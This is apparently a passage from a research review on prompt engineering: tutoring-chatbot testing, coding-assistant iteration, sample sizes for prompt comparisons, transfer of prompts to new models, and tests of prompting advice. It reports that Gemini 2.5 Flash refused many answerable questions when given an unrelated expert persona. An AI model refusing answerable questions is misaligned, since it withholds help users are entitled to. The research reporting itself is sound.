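Thirty-six of the chatbots reached users. The ones their builders had tested more did not fail less often, although 36 is too few to rule out a modest benefit. Xiao and colleagues suspect that the builders tested the wrong things. The builders had already tried 91% of the routine kinds of request that users made of each chatbot, but only 6 of the 23 kinds of misuse, such as asking for the answer to an exercise or trying to get around the chatbot's rules.

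Some chatbots failed in these situations. In 38% of the failures with users, the chatbot gave away an answer, compared with 4% in the builders' own conversations. In 92% of these cases, the prompt already included an instruction not to give direct answers. The builders had not checked whether the chatbot would follow this rule under pressure. A teacher who plays the student probably tends to play a cooperative one.

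People who use a chatbot for their own purposes seem much more persistent. *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index* reports that about 86% of the 9,830 conversations with its chatbot Claude that Anthropic analyzed for the index included iteration and refinement. Users clarified their goal in about half of the conversations and gave examples of good output in around 41%. These figures do not contradict the findings about chatbot builders. Someone who asks Claude to shorten a letter is improving one output and can see whether it got better, whereas a teacher writing a chatbot's instructions has to judge them by conversations that haven't happened yet.

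Programmers work similarly. In *Programming by Chat*, Tang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 74,998 messages that 899 developers sent to the coding assistants Cursor and GitHub Copilot. The developers seldom specified a complete task at the start. They gave an instruction, looked at the result and added the next requirement, a pattern the researchers call progressive specification. When something broke, they tended to describe the symptom or paste in the error message and let the assistant diagnose the problem. The messages came from people who had published their chat histories, mostly in small personal projects, so teams at large companies may work differently.

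This revises the picture from 2023. These developers still worked by trial and error, but much of their effort went into the requirements and the code, and error messages gave them better feedback than a chatbot's vague reply would have. Agents, which are models that run in a loop and use tools, can need even fewer messages. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (Sohail, Kurmantayev and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,581 pull requests, or proposed code changes, written by Copilot's agent. No human intervened in 58% of them. When developers did intervene, they went through a median of two rounds with the agent.

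Developers can abandon a proposal without comment, so a lack of intervention doesn't mean the first attempt was good. In *SWE-chat*, a collection of almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) found that only 59% of the code the agents produced survived into the versions developers saved. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an earlier figure of 44%, based on 6,000 sessions.

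### The gulf of envisioning

Norman described two gaps that a user of any system has to cross. The gulf of execution lies between what the user intends and the actions the system accepts. The gulf of evaluation lies between what the system shows and the user's understanding of it. *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea, Agrawala and colleagues, 2024) argues that language models narrow the gulf of execution, because users can type what they want. But users must first work out what they want in enough detail to ask for it, and the paper argues that language models make this step harder. Designers of ordinary software could mostly take it for granted.

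Subramonyam and colleagues use the term "gulf of envisioning" for the distance between a person's first intention and a prompt that will produce a good result. Their example is the prompt "Write a toast for Taylor." The model can write one immediately, but the user may want a warm, funny five-minute speech for a best friend's retirement party, with good wishes for Taylor's golf. To ask for that, the user has to imagine the speech before seeing any draft and guess which details the model needs. The researchers divide the gulf into three gaps, each corresponding to a failure observed in the user studies.

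| Gap | What the user doesn't know | Observed failure |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | What the model can do | IBM employees struggled with instructions for what the model should say when it lacked the answer, and 40% of their edits to these undid or redid earlier ones |
| Instruction gap | How to tell the model what to do | Eleven of 16 PowerPoint and Excel users couldn't express what they wanted in the software's terms |
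| Intentionality gap | What to expect from the output and how to judge it | Twelve of 16 users considered the improved assistant accurate on the PowerPoint tasks, although none of them finished one |

The link to the capability gap is the least certain, because the IBM logs don't record why people reversed their edits. But the experts who made the cooking chatbot had trouble with the same kind of instruction, so some IBM employees may have been rewording a request their model could not reliably fulfill.

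The gaps are harder to tell apart in use than in a table. The person who typed "flip" and "move" could not tell whether PowerPoint lacked the effect, the words were wrong, or the answer was right but the menu was hard to find. The framework comes from cognitive psychology and interface design theory. It classifies the difficulties but does not predict which prompt will succeed.

It does help explain why trying things out is only a partial remedy. The user can see from a first draft what the prompt was missing, which narrows the gulf. But Subramonyam and colleagues cite research in which people fixate on the first examples they see. Someone who gets a passable toast for Taylor may spend the next ten prompts polishing it and never consider a different speech.

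### How many runs does a fair comparison take?

Even a user who can judge every output correctly will learn little from a few runs. Suppose one prompt succeeds 60% of the time and another 70%, and the user wants to establish that they differ. Researchers usually design such a test with 5% significance and 80% power. The first means that if the prompts were equally good, the test would wrongly report a difference 5% of the time. The second means that if the difference is real, the test will detect it 80% of the time. The number of runs needed for each prompt is approximately

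n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal distribution for the chosen significance and power. The expression in square brackets measures how much the results vary from run to run. With rates of 0.6 and 0.7, it is 0.24 + 0.21 = 0.45, and the squared difference between the rates is 0.01. The formula gives 7.84 × 0.45 / 0.01, or about 353 runs of each prompt.

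That is more than 700 runs for one comparison. The IBM employees submitted a new prompt after a median of 32 seconds. At that pace, 700 runs would take more than six hours, but their median session lasted 39 minutes.

The number of runs needed depends on the size of the difference. Telling a 60% success rate from a 90% one takes about 29 runs of each prompt, while telling 60% from 65% takes nearly 1,500. Casual testing can therefore show that a prompt is hopeless or that a change helped enormously, but it can't detect the small improvements that many edits aim at.

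If the user runs the 60% prompt and the 70% prompt five times each, the better prompt scores higher only 50% of the time. The worse one scores higher 25% of the time, and they tie 25% of the time. A user who chooses the higher scorer, and tosses a coin after a tie, picks the better prompt 63% of the time.

Someone just choosing between two prompts can reasonably accept weaker evidence than a scientist would, because picking the slightly worse one does little harm. About 32 runs of each prompt are enough to pick the better one 80% of the time, but few people in these studies ran close to that many.

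People who try many prompts can also mistake a lucky prompt for a better one. If ten prompts each succeed 60% of the time and a user runs each one five times, there is a 55% chance that at least one will succeed all five times. The user would keep that prompt and might recommend its wording to others. Some of the keywords that circulate in online forums may owe their reputation to this kind of luck.

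More runs also can't make up for unrepresentative test cases. A teacher could ask a chatbot 350 sincere questions and still not know what it will do when a student demands the answer.

### What training changes

Advice alone seems to change little. Only 5 of the 16 PowerPoint and Excel users used the prompt suggestions that appeared as they worked. Others found it faster to keep revising their own prompts, and about half were confident they already knew how to write prompts.

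A template changes prompts more, though partly because it supplies some of the text. The course that Xiao and colleagues studied gave educators a starter prompt with blanks and stock sentences. Afterwards, 88% of the chatbot prompts assigned the model a role and 90% described the users or the setting, both of which the template covered. The course also taught techniques that the template didn't include. Only 31% of prompts included worked examples, and 2% used chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Among prompts where educators hadn't written their own style instruction, 96% still had the template's stock sentence, and 13% of all prompts still contained unfilled blanks. The course had no test at the start, so its effect on participants' skill is unknown.

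The evidence for practice with feedback is stronger. In *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?*, Ma, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue that software can increasingly handle techniques such as assigning a role, but only the user knows the requirements for a particular task. They randomly assigned 30 novices to conventional prompt engineering training or to practice in stating requirements. In the practice sessions, a program compared the learner's requirements with a reference list and commented on errors. When one learner asked for a 6×8 game grid, for example, the program replied that the dimensions seemed to be reversed.

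Before and after the training, participants saw examples of how a chatbot, such as a travel adviser, behaved and wrote a prompt to reproduce that behavior. The researchers graded both the requirements in the prompt and the resulting output. Scores rose by 20% in the group that had practiced stating requirements and by 1% in the other. Prompts with better requirements also tended to have better outputs.

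Ma and colleagues then checked whether software could make the training unnecessary. A prompt optimizer, a program that improves prompts automatically, raised the quality of the requirements somewhat but did not close the gap between the groups. They also switched from GPT-4o to o3-mini, a reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. Its outputs followed the stated requirements more closely, so leaving out a requirement still mattered.

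The experiment was small, and its test resembled the practice one group had received. Participants could also infer the requirements from examples, so the training may help people notice and express requirements more than it helps them decide what they want, which was the problem with the toast for Taylor.

A checklist can provide some of the same discipline with almost no effort. *Less Back-and-Forth* (Ghosh, 2026) compared three ways of giving ChatGPT, Claude and Grok the same tasks. The first was a short prompt such as "Plan a vacation in Europe." The second expanded it using a checklist that covered the model's role or rules, the context and the format of the answer. In the third, the model asked one to three questions before answering. The short prompts averaged 5.67 out of 8 points, the checklist prompts 7.50 and the prompts with questions 6.67. The largest gain was in coding, where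 "Generate code for user input" scored 4.67 and its expanded version 7.83.

The short prompts were vague by design, so they were easy to improve on. The expanded ones also added information, such as a budget for the vacation or a programming language for the code, which may have helped more than the structure did. The people running the comparison scored the answers themselves and could see which kind of prompt had produced each one. Letting the model ask questions suits users who don't know what to include, but the benefit varied. Claude scored 7.38 with questions and 7.25 with the checklist, while Grok fell from 7.38 with the checklist to 5.50 with questions because some of its final answers strayed from the task. A different person ran each model, so some of that difference may come from the scorers.

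## Does the effort pay, and does it carry over to a new model?

A prompt that someone spends days refining may have to work with a different model a year later. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes a product that assists contact center workers and handles 5.3 million chats a month. The company behind it has had to switch language models roughly every 12 months because providers retire old ones. The value of prompt engineering therefore depends on how much it improves the output and how much of that improvement carries over to the next model.

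In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2026) measured this in two experiments. In the first, run in December 2023, 1,893 people each tried to copy one of 15 target images, such as an abstract painting or a woman holding a shopping basket, by writing prompts. They had 25 minutes to submit at least ten prompts. Each earned $4, and the best fifth earned another $8.

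The researchers randomly gave each participant one of three versions of OpenAI's image generator: DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with a language model rewriting every prompt first. Participants didn't know which version they had. The generators kept no memory of earlier prompts, so each prompt had to describe the whole picture.

To reduce the effect of luck, the researchers later generated ten images from each prompt. They compared each image with the target using CLIP, a neural network that turns images into lists of numbers, so that similar images get similar lists. The score was the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 when the lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction. The average score over the ten images estimates E[u(y)] from the search problem, where u is the similarity to the target.

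Participants using DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher on average than those using DALL-E 2, a small difference of about 0.19 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen DALL-E 3 prompt would score higher than a randomly chosen DALL-E 2 prompt only about 55% of the time.

### Old prompts on the new model

The people with DALL-E 3 had a better model, but they may also have written better prompts for it. To separate the two, the researchers ran each group's prompts on both models. Let Q(model, prompts) be the average score for a combination. The total gain then splits into two parts:

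Q(new, new) − Q(old, old) = [Q(new, old) − Q(old, old)] + [Q(new, new) − Q(new, old)]

The first bracket is the model effect, the gain from running the old prompts on the new model. The second is the prompting effect, the further gain from using prompts that people wrote for the new model. The table shows each combination's score relative to DALL-E 2 with the prompts people wrote for it.

| | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
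|---|---|---|
| Prompts written for DALL-E 2 | 0 | +0.0084 |
| Prompts written for DALL-E 3 | +0.0020 | +0.0164 |

The model effect was 51% of the gain and the prompting effect 48%. (They don't add up to 100% because the researchers estimated them separately.) The old prompts therefore carried over and did better on the new model, but they achieved only about half of the available gain. Prompts written for DALL-E 3 brought no statistically detectable benefit on DALL-E 2, probably because the older model couldn't use the extra detail.

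The even split between model and prompts depends on which changes first. If the prompts change first, while the model is still DALL-E 2, they add 0.0020, or 12% of the gain, and the new model adds the other 88%. So most of the prompting effect appears only with the better model. Jahani and colleagues changed the model first, which suits a user who already has the new model and is wondering whether to revise old prompts.

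The estimate is also imprecise. The prompting effect has a p-value of 0.024, which implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.001 to 0.015, so prompting could account for anywhere from a small part of the gain to most of it. With other measures of success, the model's share was 43% or 54%. The researchers preregistered their main hypotheses but listed rerunning the prompts only as a possible exploratory analysis.

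Nobody in the experiment went through an upgrade, either. The prompting effect comes from comparing people who had practiced on DALL-E 3 with others who had practiced on DALL-E 2, so it doesn't directly measure how much someone would gain by revising an existing prompt.

### What ten tries achieved

Participants with DALL-E 3 wrote prompts that were 24% longer, and the gap widened over the ten tries. Nouns and adjectives made up about the same share of the words in both groups, so the extra length was probably description rather than padding. Jahani and colleagues also report that the DALL-E 3 group reused more of their earlier prompts, but in the tests they had planned in advance, they found no significant difference between the groups in how similar successive prompts were.

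The average score rose over the attempts, after a dip at the second. This is better evidence of learning than the fact that the best attempt beat the first in every group, because the best of ten attempts would beat the first 90% of the time even if no one improved. Jahani and colleagues also found that refining a prompt worked better than starting over, and that people tended to build on prompts whose images had come out well by luck.

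*What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (2025), another study of copying, is less encouraging about deliberate edits. It tested ten image models, and people rated the attempted copies unsatisfactory 60% of the time. When users could revise their prompts several times, they got closer to the target only 62% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A program that edited the user's first prompt without knowing the target could match more than half of the improvement. Much of the benefit of iteration may therefore come from producing several versions rather than from the intent behind each change. A smaller experiment with language models had similar results.

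### The hidden rewriter

At the time, DALL-E 3 sent every prompt to GPT-4 by default, which usually added detail before passing the prompt to the image generator. The third group in the copying experiment used this default without knowing that their prompts were being rewritten. They scored only 0.0069 higher than the DALL-E 2 group, so the rewriting erased 58% of the gain from the new model (95% confidence interval 40% to 76%).

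The old DALL-E 2 prompts gained 0.0084 when run on DALL-E 3 without the default rewriting. Prompts written for DALL-E 3 did about as well with the rewriting on, so the rewriting canceled roughly the whole benefit of writing prompts for the new model.

Jahani and colleagues read some of the rewritten prompts and found that GPT-4 often added details or changed the meaning. Added detail can make a picture more attractive but less like the target image. For example, one participant asked for a mostly white painting with red and blue lines in the center. If a rewriter adds a golden sunset to that prompt, the result will be further from the target.

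Hidden rewriting probably also makes it harder to learn from each try. A user who removes one word can't tell whether the picture changed because of that word or because GPT-4 expanded the new prompt differently.

The true loss from rewriting may be greater than 58%, because the researchers couldn't turn rewriting off completely for the comparison group. They added a hidden instruction telling GPT-4 to use each prompt as it was, but GPT-4 still changed 59% of them. These changes were smaller than in the group with ordinary rewriting. On a scale where 100 means identical to the original prompt, the prompts that reached the image generator averaged 77 in the comparison group and 44 in the ordinary rewriting group.

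### A logo for a brewery

Copying a picture is an unusual task because the user can see exactly what the output should look like. In the second experiment, run in mid-2025 with the same three versions of DALL-E, 1,857 people designed logos from short briefs. One brief was for Green Pine Brewery, a family-owned business in Vermont that wanted a pine tree, hops and barley in its logo.

There was no target to compare the logos with, so a small language model, GPT-4.1 nano, judged nearly 21 million pairs of them. The researchers turned its choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every logo i a strength βᵢ such that

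P(i beats j) = e^βᵢ / (e^βᵢ + e^βⱼ).

DALL-E 3 raised the average logo's strength by 0.81, enough of an advantage to win 69% of comparisons. Running the old DALL-E 2 prompts on DALL-E 3 raised it by 0.75, enough to win 68%. The model effect was thus about 93% of the gain. The prompting effect was about 7% and not statistically distinguishable from zero, although people with DALL-E 3 again wrote prompts about 25% longer. Hidden rewriting did no detectable harm here, changing the gain by +3.2% (confidence interval −5.6% to +12.1%).

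The brief may explain much of the difference between the experiments. It stated in words what the logo needed, so a participant could give the model most of the relevant information by copying the brief into the prompt, whereas someone reproducing a picture had to find words for everything in it.

The judging may also have hidden some of the benefit of better prompts. A small model may overlook details that a brewery owner would care about, and the researchers scored only one image per prompt instead of averaging ten. They also asked people to compare about 19,000 pairs, but these people often disagreed so much that their judgments couldn't serve as a reliable check on the language model.

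MIT Sloan's *Study*, a news article about the research, states in its headline that generative AI results depend on prompts as much as on models. The logo experiment doesn't support such a general claim. Even in the copying experiment, the equal split between prompts and model applies only to the gain from one upgrade, not to the overall quality of the pictures.

Many real tasks fall between the two experiments. Agrawala had no finished picture of his *Blade Runner* church to copy, but he cared about far more details than a short brief would contain, so neither percentage applies directly to a case like his. Both experiments also used old image generators without memory, while users of conversational tools can ask for changes to the previous picture.

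### Should a better model mean more effort?

Jahani and colleagues also give a mathematical account of how users might respond to an upgrade. Let θ be the model's capacity, s the user's skill and x the effort put into prompts, with each unit of effort costing k. The quality of the output is

Q = 1 − e^(−θsx),

which approaches 1 as effort increases, with each further unit adding less. The user chooses the effort that maximizes Q − kx. Setting the derivative to zero gives θs · e^(−θsx) = k, and therefore

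x* = ln(θs/k) / (θs).

A better model gives the user a reason to put in more effort, because each unit achieves more, but it also reduces the effort needed to get close to the maximum. The derivative of x* with respect to θ is [1 − ln(θs/k)] / (θ²s), so a better model raises x* only when θs is less than e times k, or about 2.7k.

In a 2025 preprint, Jahani and colleagues wrote that the best level of effort rises with the model's capacity, but in the published version they said only that it may change. The correction matters because they assume that effort is little burden to the user, with k close to zero, and in that case their formula makes the best level of effort fall as capacity rises. The table shows the effect of raising capacity from 0.25 to 0.5 for a user with a skill of 1.

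| Cost of effort, k | Best effort, old and new model | Quality on old model | Quality on new model with old effort | Quality on new model with new effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.9 and 1.8 | 20% | 36% | 60% |
| 0.01 | 12.9 and 7.8 | 96% | 99.8% | 98% |

The prompting effect is positive when effort is burdensome, because the upgrade makes more of it worthwhile. It is negative when effort is a light burden, because the user was already close to the maximum and can now save effort with little loss of quality. The participants wrote longer prompts with the better model, which does not fit the second case. But they had to submit ten prompts and could win a bonus, so they weren't free to balance quality against effort as the formula requires. The measured split between model and prompting comes directly from the scores, so it doesn't depend on the formula.

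The formula also predicts that better models narrow the differences between users. The highest quality worth reaching is 1 − k/(θs), so with k at 0.01, the same upgrade raises a user with a skill of 0.5 from 92% to 96% and a user with a skill of 1 from 96% to 98%. The copying experiment showed this pattern, with a gain of about 0.022 at the bottom of the ranking and roughly half that at the top. The prompting effect didn't differ significantly across the ranking.

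The preprint treats this ranking as a measure of skill, but it is based on people's results, which also depend on luck. The published version therefore calls it an "outcome quantile." Experience didn't seem to help much. Frequent programmers did worse, and people who said they used generative AI only a little did better on one measure of similarity. The researchers tested many such traits, so some of these differences may be due to chance, but nothing suggests that people needed expertise to benefit from adapting their prompts.

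### Moving a company's prompts

In both experiments, old prompts did better on average with the new model, but a company also has to worry about the tasks that get worse. Suppose a prompt handles 80 of 100 test tasks correctly with the old model and 87 with the new one. The new model may have fixed 12 tasks and broken 5, and customers who relied on those 5 will notice.

*Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how the company Tursio adapts its prompts to a new model. Its developers run a set of test tasks on the new model and rewrite the prompts for those that fail, using a guide to prompting that model. They repeat this until every test passes, then check the application's current workload. If anything fails there, they add it to the test set and start again.

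Tursio's first migration took a couple of months, and this procedure cut the time to a couple of weeks. For a product that has to change models every year, that reduces migration from about a sixth of the year to about 4%. Some of the saving may come from experience, since the first migration is likely to be the slowest. The test set is also reusable, since what users need from the output stays the same even when the new model requires different wording.

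Choosing the new model is harder because its score depends on the prompt. Suppose the old model scores 80% with a prompt that developers have refined for a year, and a candidate scores 78% with the same prompt. The candidate might score 88% with a prompt written for it. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* therefore recommends avoiding, where possible, judging a candidate on a poorly suited prompt. This makes the comparison more work, because developers have to adapt the prompt for every candidate they take seriously and put similar effort into each one. Otherwise, the model with the most carefully refined prompt will have an unfair advantage.

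Revising a prompt only where the new model fails is also risky, because a correction can remove an instruction that other tasks still need. *Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation* (2025) presents software that starts from the old prompt and tries to preserve the parts that work while it corrects the rest.

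## How much does wording still matter?

A company that moves a prompt to a new model needs to know which parts to rewrite. If small changes in wording can greatly change the results, every phrase is worth testing. Otherwise, the company can concentrate on what it is asking the model to do.

The belief that tiny changes to a prompt matter comes largely from experiments on older models. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) took prompts that contained a few examples and changed only the capitalization, the spacing and the characters separating their parts. With LLaMA-2-13B, an open-weight model from Meta, accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between equivalent formats. Larger models, more examples and training to follow instructions did not remove this sensitivity. A format's performance with one model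 was also a poor guide to its performance with another.

In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models on 39 tasks, with 6.5 million test cases in all, and found that paraphrasing the instructions could change which model scored best. They recommended averaging a model's score over many instructions to measure how robust it is. For choosing a model for a product, they recommended comparing the candidates using the best instruction for each, since that is what the product would use.

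Sadrieh cites another experiment from 2024, in which Llama-2-70B-chat scored about 55% with its best prompt and 9% with its worst. Such gaps are between the best and worst of many prompts, so two prompts picked at random would usually score closer together. Even so, the gaps made careful wording look essential.

### Four tests of popular advice

In 2025, a group at Wharton, the business school of the University of Pennsylvania, published four reports on common prompting advice. All four used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People with a PhD in the subject get about 65% right, and skilled non-experts with web access get 34%. Two of the reports added questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers subjects such as engineering and law.

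| Advice tested | Models | Questions | Runs of each question per prompt | Effect on average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be polite, or give orders | 2 | 198 | 100 | Differences roughly cancel out |
| Ask for step-by-step thinking | 8 | 198 | 25 | Moderate gains for most older models, little for reasoning models |
| Threaten the model or offer a tip | 5 | 298 | 25 | No reliable gain |
| Tell the model it is an expert | 6 | 498 | 25 | No reliable gain |

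*Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of politeness on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini by starting prompts with either "Please answer the following question" or "I order you to answer the following question." GPT-4o's accuracy on single questions differed by up to 60 percentage points between the two. Each wording did better on some questions, so the choice hardly mattered over the whole set. However, removing the instruction on how to format the answer lowered the scores.

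A difference of 60 points is too large to be luck. If both prompts succeeded half the time, 100 runs of each would typically produce a gap of about 7 points. But the researchers ran the test at temperature zero, which may have magnified the effect of the wording. At that setting, even a small change in probability can switch a model from almost always wrong to almost always right.

### Thinking step by step

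Chain-of-thought prompting was once among the most useful techniques. *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) compared "Think step by step" with an instruction to answer directly, without explanation or thinking. Among models without built-in reasoning, the step-by-step prompt raised average accuracy by 13.5 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o-mini's gain of 4.4 points was not statistically significant.

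These figures overstate what a user would gain by adding the phrase to an ordinary question. Many of the models wrote out some reasoning even when the prompt didn't mention it, so part of the gain came from no longer forbidding it.

The extra reasoning also made some models less consistent. The share of questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro answered correctly in all 25 attempts fell by 17.2 percentage points. A model can do better on average and still do worse on this measure. If reasoning raises its success rate on a hard question from 20% to 60%, its average rises considerably, but it will still almost never get that question right 25 times in a row. If reasoning also makes it err 2% of the time on a question it used to answer perfectly, it will get all 25 attempts right only about 60% of the time (0.98^25).

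Asking reasoning models to reason step by step, which they do anyway, helped little. The average score rose by 2.9 points for o3-mini and 3.1 for o4-mini, and fell by 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Answers took 20% to 80% longer, which added about 10 to 20 seconds.

### Threats, tips and experts

Google co-founder Sergey Brin has said that models tend to do better when people threaten them. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, tested eight additions to a plain prompt, including a threat to kick a puppy and the offer of a trillion-dollar tip. On GPQA, only 5 of the 40 comparisons with the plain prompt were significant, and the effects were small. One threat, an email saying that the model would be shut down if it ever answered wrongly, lowered the scores of two Gemini models, which sometimes responded to the email and ignored the question.

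On single questions, the additions changed accuracy by up to 36 points. This is weaker evidence than the 60-point differences in the politeness test, because the researchers ran each question only 25 times per prompt. If a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly with or without an addition, the addition will still appear to raise accuracy by at least 36 points in about 0.8% of comparisons. The GPQA test involved nearly 8,000 comparisons (198 questions, eight additions and five models), so luck alone probably produced some swings of that size.

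In *Playing Pretend*, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) gave models the persona of a world-class expert in physics, law or another field. On GPQA, no expert persona reliably improved on the plain prompt, even when the expertise matched the question. With the persona of an expert in an unrelated field, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to answer in an average of 10.6 out of 25 runs, usually on the grounds that it lacked the relevant expertise. Personas with little knowledge, such as a toddler who thinks the moon is made of cheese, often lowered accuracy.

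Gemini 2.0 Flash was an exception in both experiments. Its accuracy on MMLU-Pro rose by up to about 9 points with an expert persona and by almost 10 with a story about needing money for a mother's cancer treatment. That story also began by calling the model an expert, which may have mattered more than the mother's illness. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no benefit from expert personas on MMLU-Pro, so they aren't worth much effort for anyone who will soon change models.

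### Right answers marked wrong

Some of the older alarm about wording may have come from the way researchers scored answers. In many experiments, a program took the multiple-choice option that the model rated most probable as its answer, instead of reading the model's written reply. Other programs searched the reply for a fixed pattern. Either method could mark a model wrong when it would have given the right answer in other words.

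In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates on six datasets. Where possible, they scored the models both by older methods and by having another language model compare each reply with the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Google's small model Gemma 2 scored from 25% to 90% under the older method, depending on the template. The standard deviation across templates was 28 points under that method and half a point when a language model judged the replies.

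The ranking of models also became steadier. Hua and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two templates put the models in the same order and close to 0 if the orders are unrelated. For four open-weight models, the average correlation rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge but only from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA Diamond, so better scoring did not always settle the order. On a set of mathematics problems, a program that recognized equivalent expressions already scored as consistently as the language model did, which suggests that the problem was crude scoring rather than the use of a program.

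People also checked the answers to 50 questions from each dataset. On 73% of the questions, the answers were either right under all 12 templates or wrong under all of them. For GPQA Diamond the figure was 52%, so on nearly half of those questions, whether the model was right depended on the template. Average accuracy can stay nearly the same across templates even when many individual answers change between right and wrong.

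Hua and colleagues did not repeat the LLaMA-2-13B experiment, so their results don't show how much of the 76-point gap was due to scoring. Rigid format requirements also cause problems outside research. If a company's software expects a single letter and the model replies with a sentence, the software fails even though the answer is right, so an instruction about format is useful there.

### Three prompts for a law school test

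The best evidence that strong models have become less sensitive to wording comes from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions with three prompts. The first simply asked for the answer. The second assigned the persona of an LSAT instructor with a perfect score and gave a method for working through each question. The third asked for only the letter of the correct answer.

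| Model and test | Plain question | Expert and method | Letter only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 1,037 questions | 98.8% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Claude Opus 4, 1,037 questions | 97.9% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B, 1,037 questions | 63.2% | 61.7% | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B, 77 questions | 53.2% | 59.7% | 70.1% |

An ordinary significance test may find no difference merely because there is too little data. Ku therefore also used an equivalence test, which checks whether the results rule out a difference of two points or more between two prompts. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, the results ruled this out in all nine comparisons. For the two smallest models they never did, even though the prompts' average scores were close, because the answers to individual questions varied too much.

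The last row of the table shows that a small test can mislead. On 77 questions, the 8-billion-parameter model appeared to do 17 points better when told to answer with only a letter, and the differences between prompts were statistically significant, but the advantage disappeared on the larger set.

The letter-only prompt didn't hurt the strong models, whereas the Wharton group's instruction to answer directly lowered some older models' scores by more than 10 points. This is probably because reasoning models think before they write the visible answer, regardless of the instructions for that answer. When Ku switched off the thinking phase through a setting, GPT-5's score fell from 98.8% to 95.5% and Claude's from 97.9% to 95.4%. Both drops are small but larger than any difference between the prompts.

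Scores near 98% leave almost no room for a prompt to help. They do leave plenty of room for it to do harm, and none of the three prompts did. But questions this easy for a model are also the ones on which wording should matter least. Let p be the probability of a right answer and z the logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). If a rewording adds a small amount δ to z, then

Δp ≈ p(1 − p)δ.

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the success rate p is 50% and about 0.02 when it is 98%. If rewording adds δ = 0.5 to the log-odds of success, a rate of 50% rises to 62%, while one of 98% rises only to 98.8%. Rewording could therefore shift the log-odds as much for a strong model as for a weak one, but barely change the strong model's success rate until the questions became harder.

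In both the politeness test and Sadrieh's comparison of templates, the effects of wording on single questions largely canceled out in the average. Someone who needs the answer to one hard question still gets the full effect, but can't know beforehand whether it will help or hurt.

### Typing errors

The Wharton and LSAT experiments changed only the instructions around a question. For *Brittlebench*, researchers at Meta altered prompts in ways that did not change the right answer. They made typing errors, dropped small words, ran words together, added stray characters at the beginning or end, and paraphrased the text. The table gives the average loss over six sets of multiple-choice questions, counting only the most harmful change of each kind.

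| Model | Damaged words | Stray characters at the edges | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 points | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 0.0 |

A language model wrote the paraphrases, and it may have made the questions easier to understand by putting them into standard English. Even so, rewording barely changed Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy, though damaged words still affected it. The small Llama model lost the most accuracy from quotation marks, spaces or line breaks that a human reader would barely notice.

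GPT-5's loss from paraphrasing seems to conflict with the LSAT result. But Ku left GPT-5's thinking phase on, while the Meta researchers allowed it only minimal reasoning and changed the questions as well as the instructions. Reasoning is unlikely to eliminate such losses. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write out its reasoning, it became more accurate, but its average loss from three kinds of damaged words fell only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

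The losses also differed enough between models that a single kind of change altered the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. Rankings can change easily when models are close together, so these shifts are less informative about any one model than the losses in the table. But they do mean that Mizrahi and colleagues' warning about comparing models with a single prompt still applies.

### Four versions of a simple question

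All the models in these experiments are at least a year old. The nearest evidence for the strongest models of late 2026 comes from the benchmark by Kelly and colleagues, which groups questions into families of four. Three questions in each family are variants that rename things, reorder clauses or change details of a picture. The variants may have different answers, so they are not strict paraphrases.

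The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. Their average fell to 86% on the stricter score, which requires sixteen right answers across a family (four tries at each of four questions). Most of that drop comes from requiring more right answers. On average, the five models answered a question correctly on all four tries about 95.5% of the time. If the four questions were unrelated, the models would pass all of them about 83% of the time (0.955^4), slightly below the measured 86%. The lower score is therefore not evidence that these models are unusually sensitive to small changes.

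Success on one version of a question is surprisingly weak evidence of success on the next. When one of the 12 best models failed anywhere in a family of four questions, its failures were usually all on one question, and it answered the other three correctly every time. A developer who tests a prompt on one customer's request could easily miss a failure on a nearly identical one.

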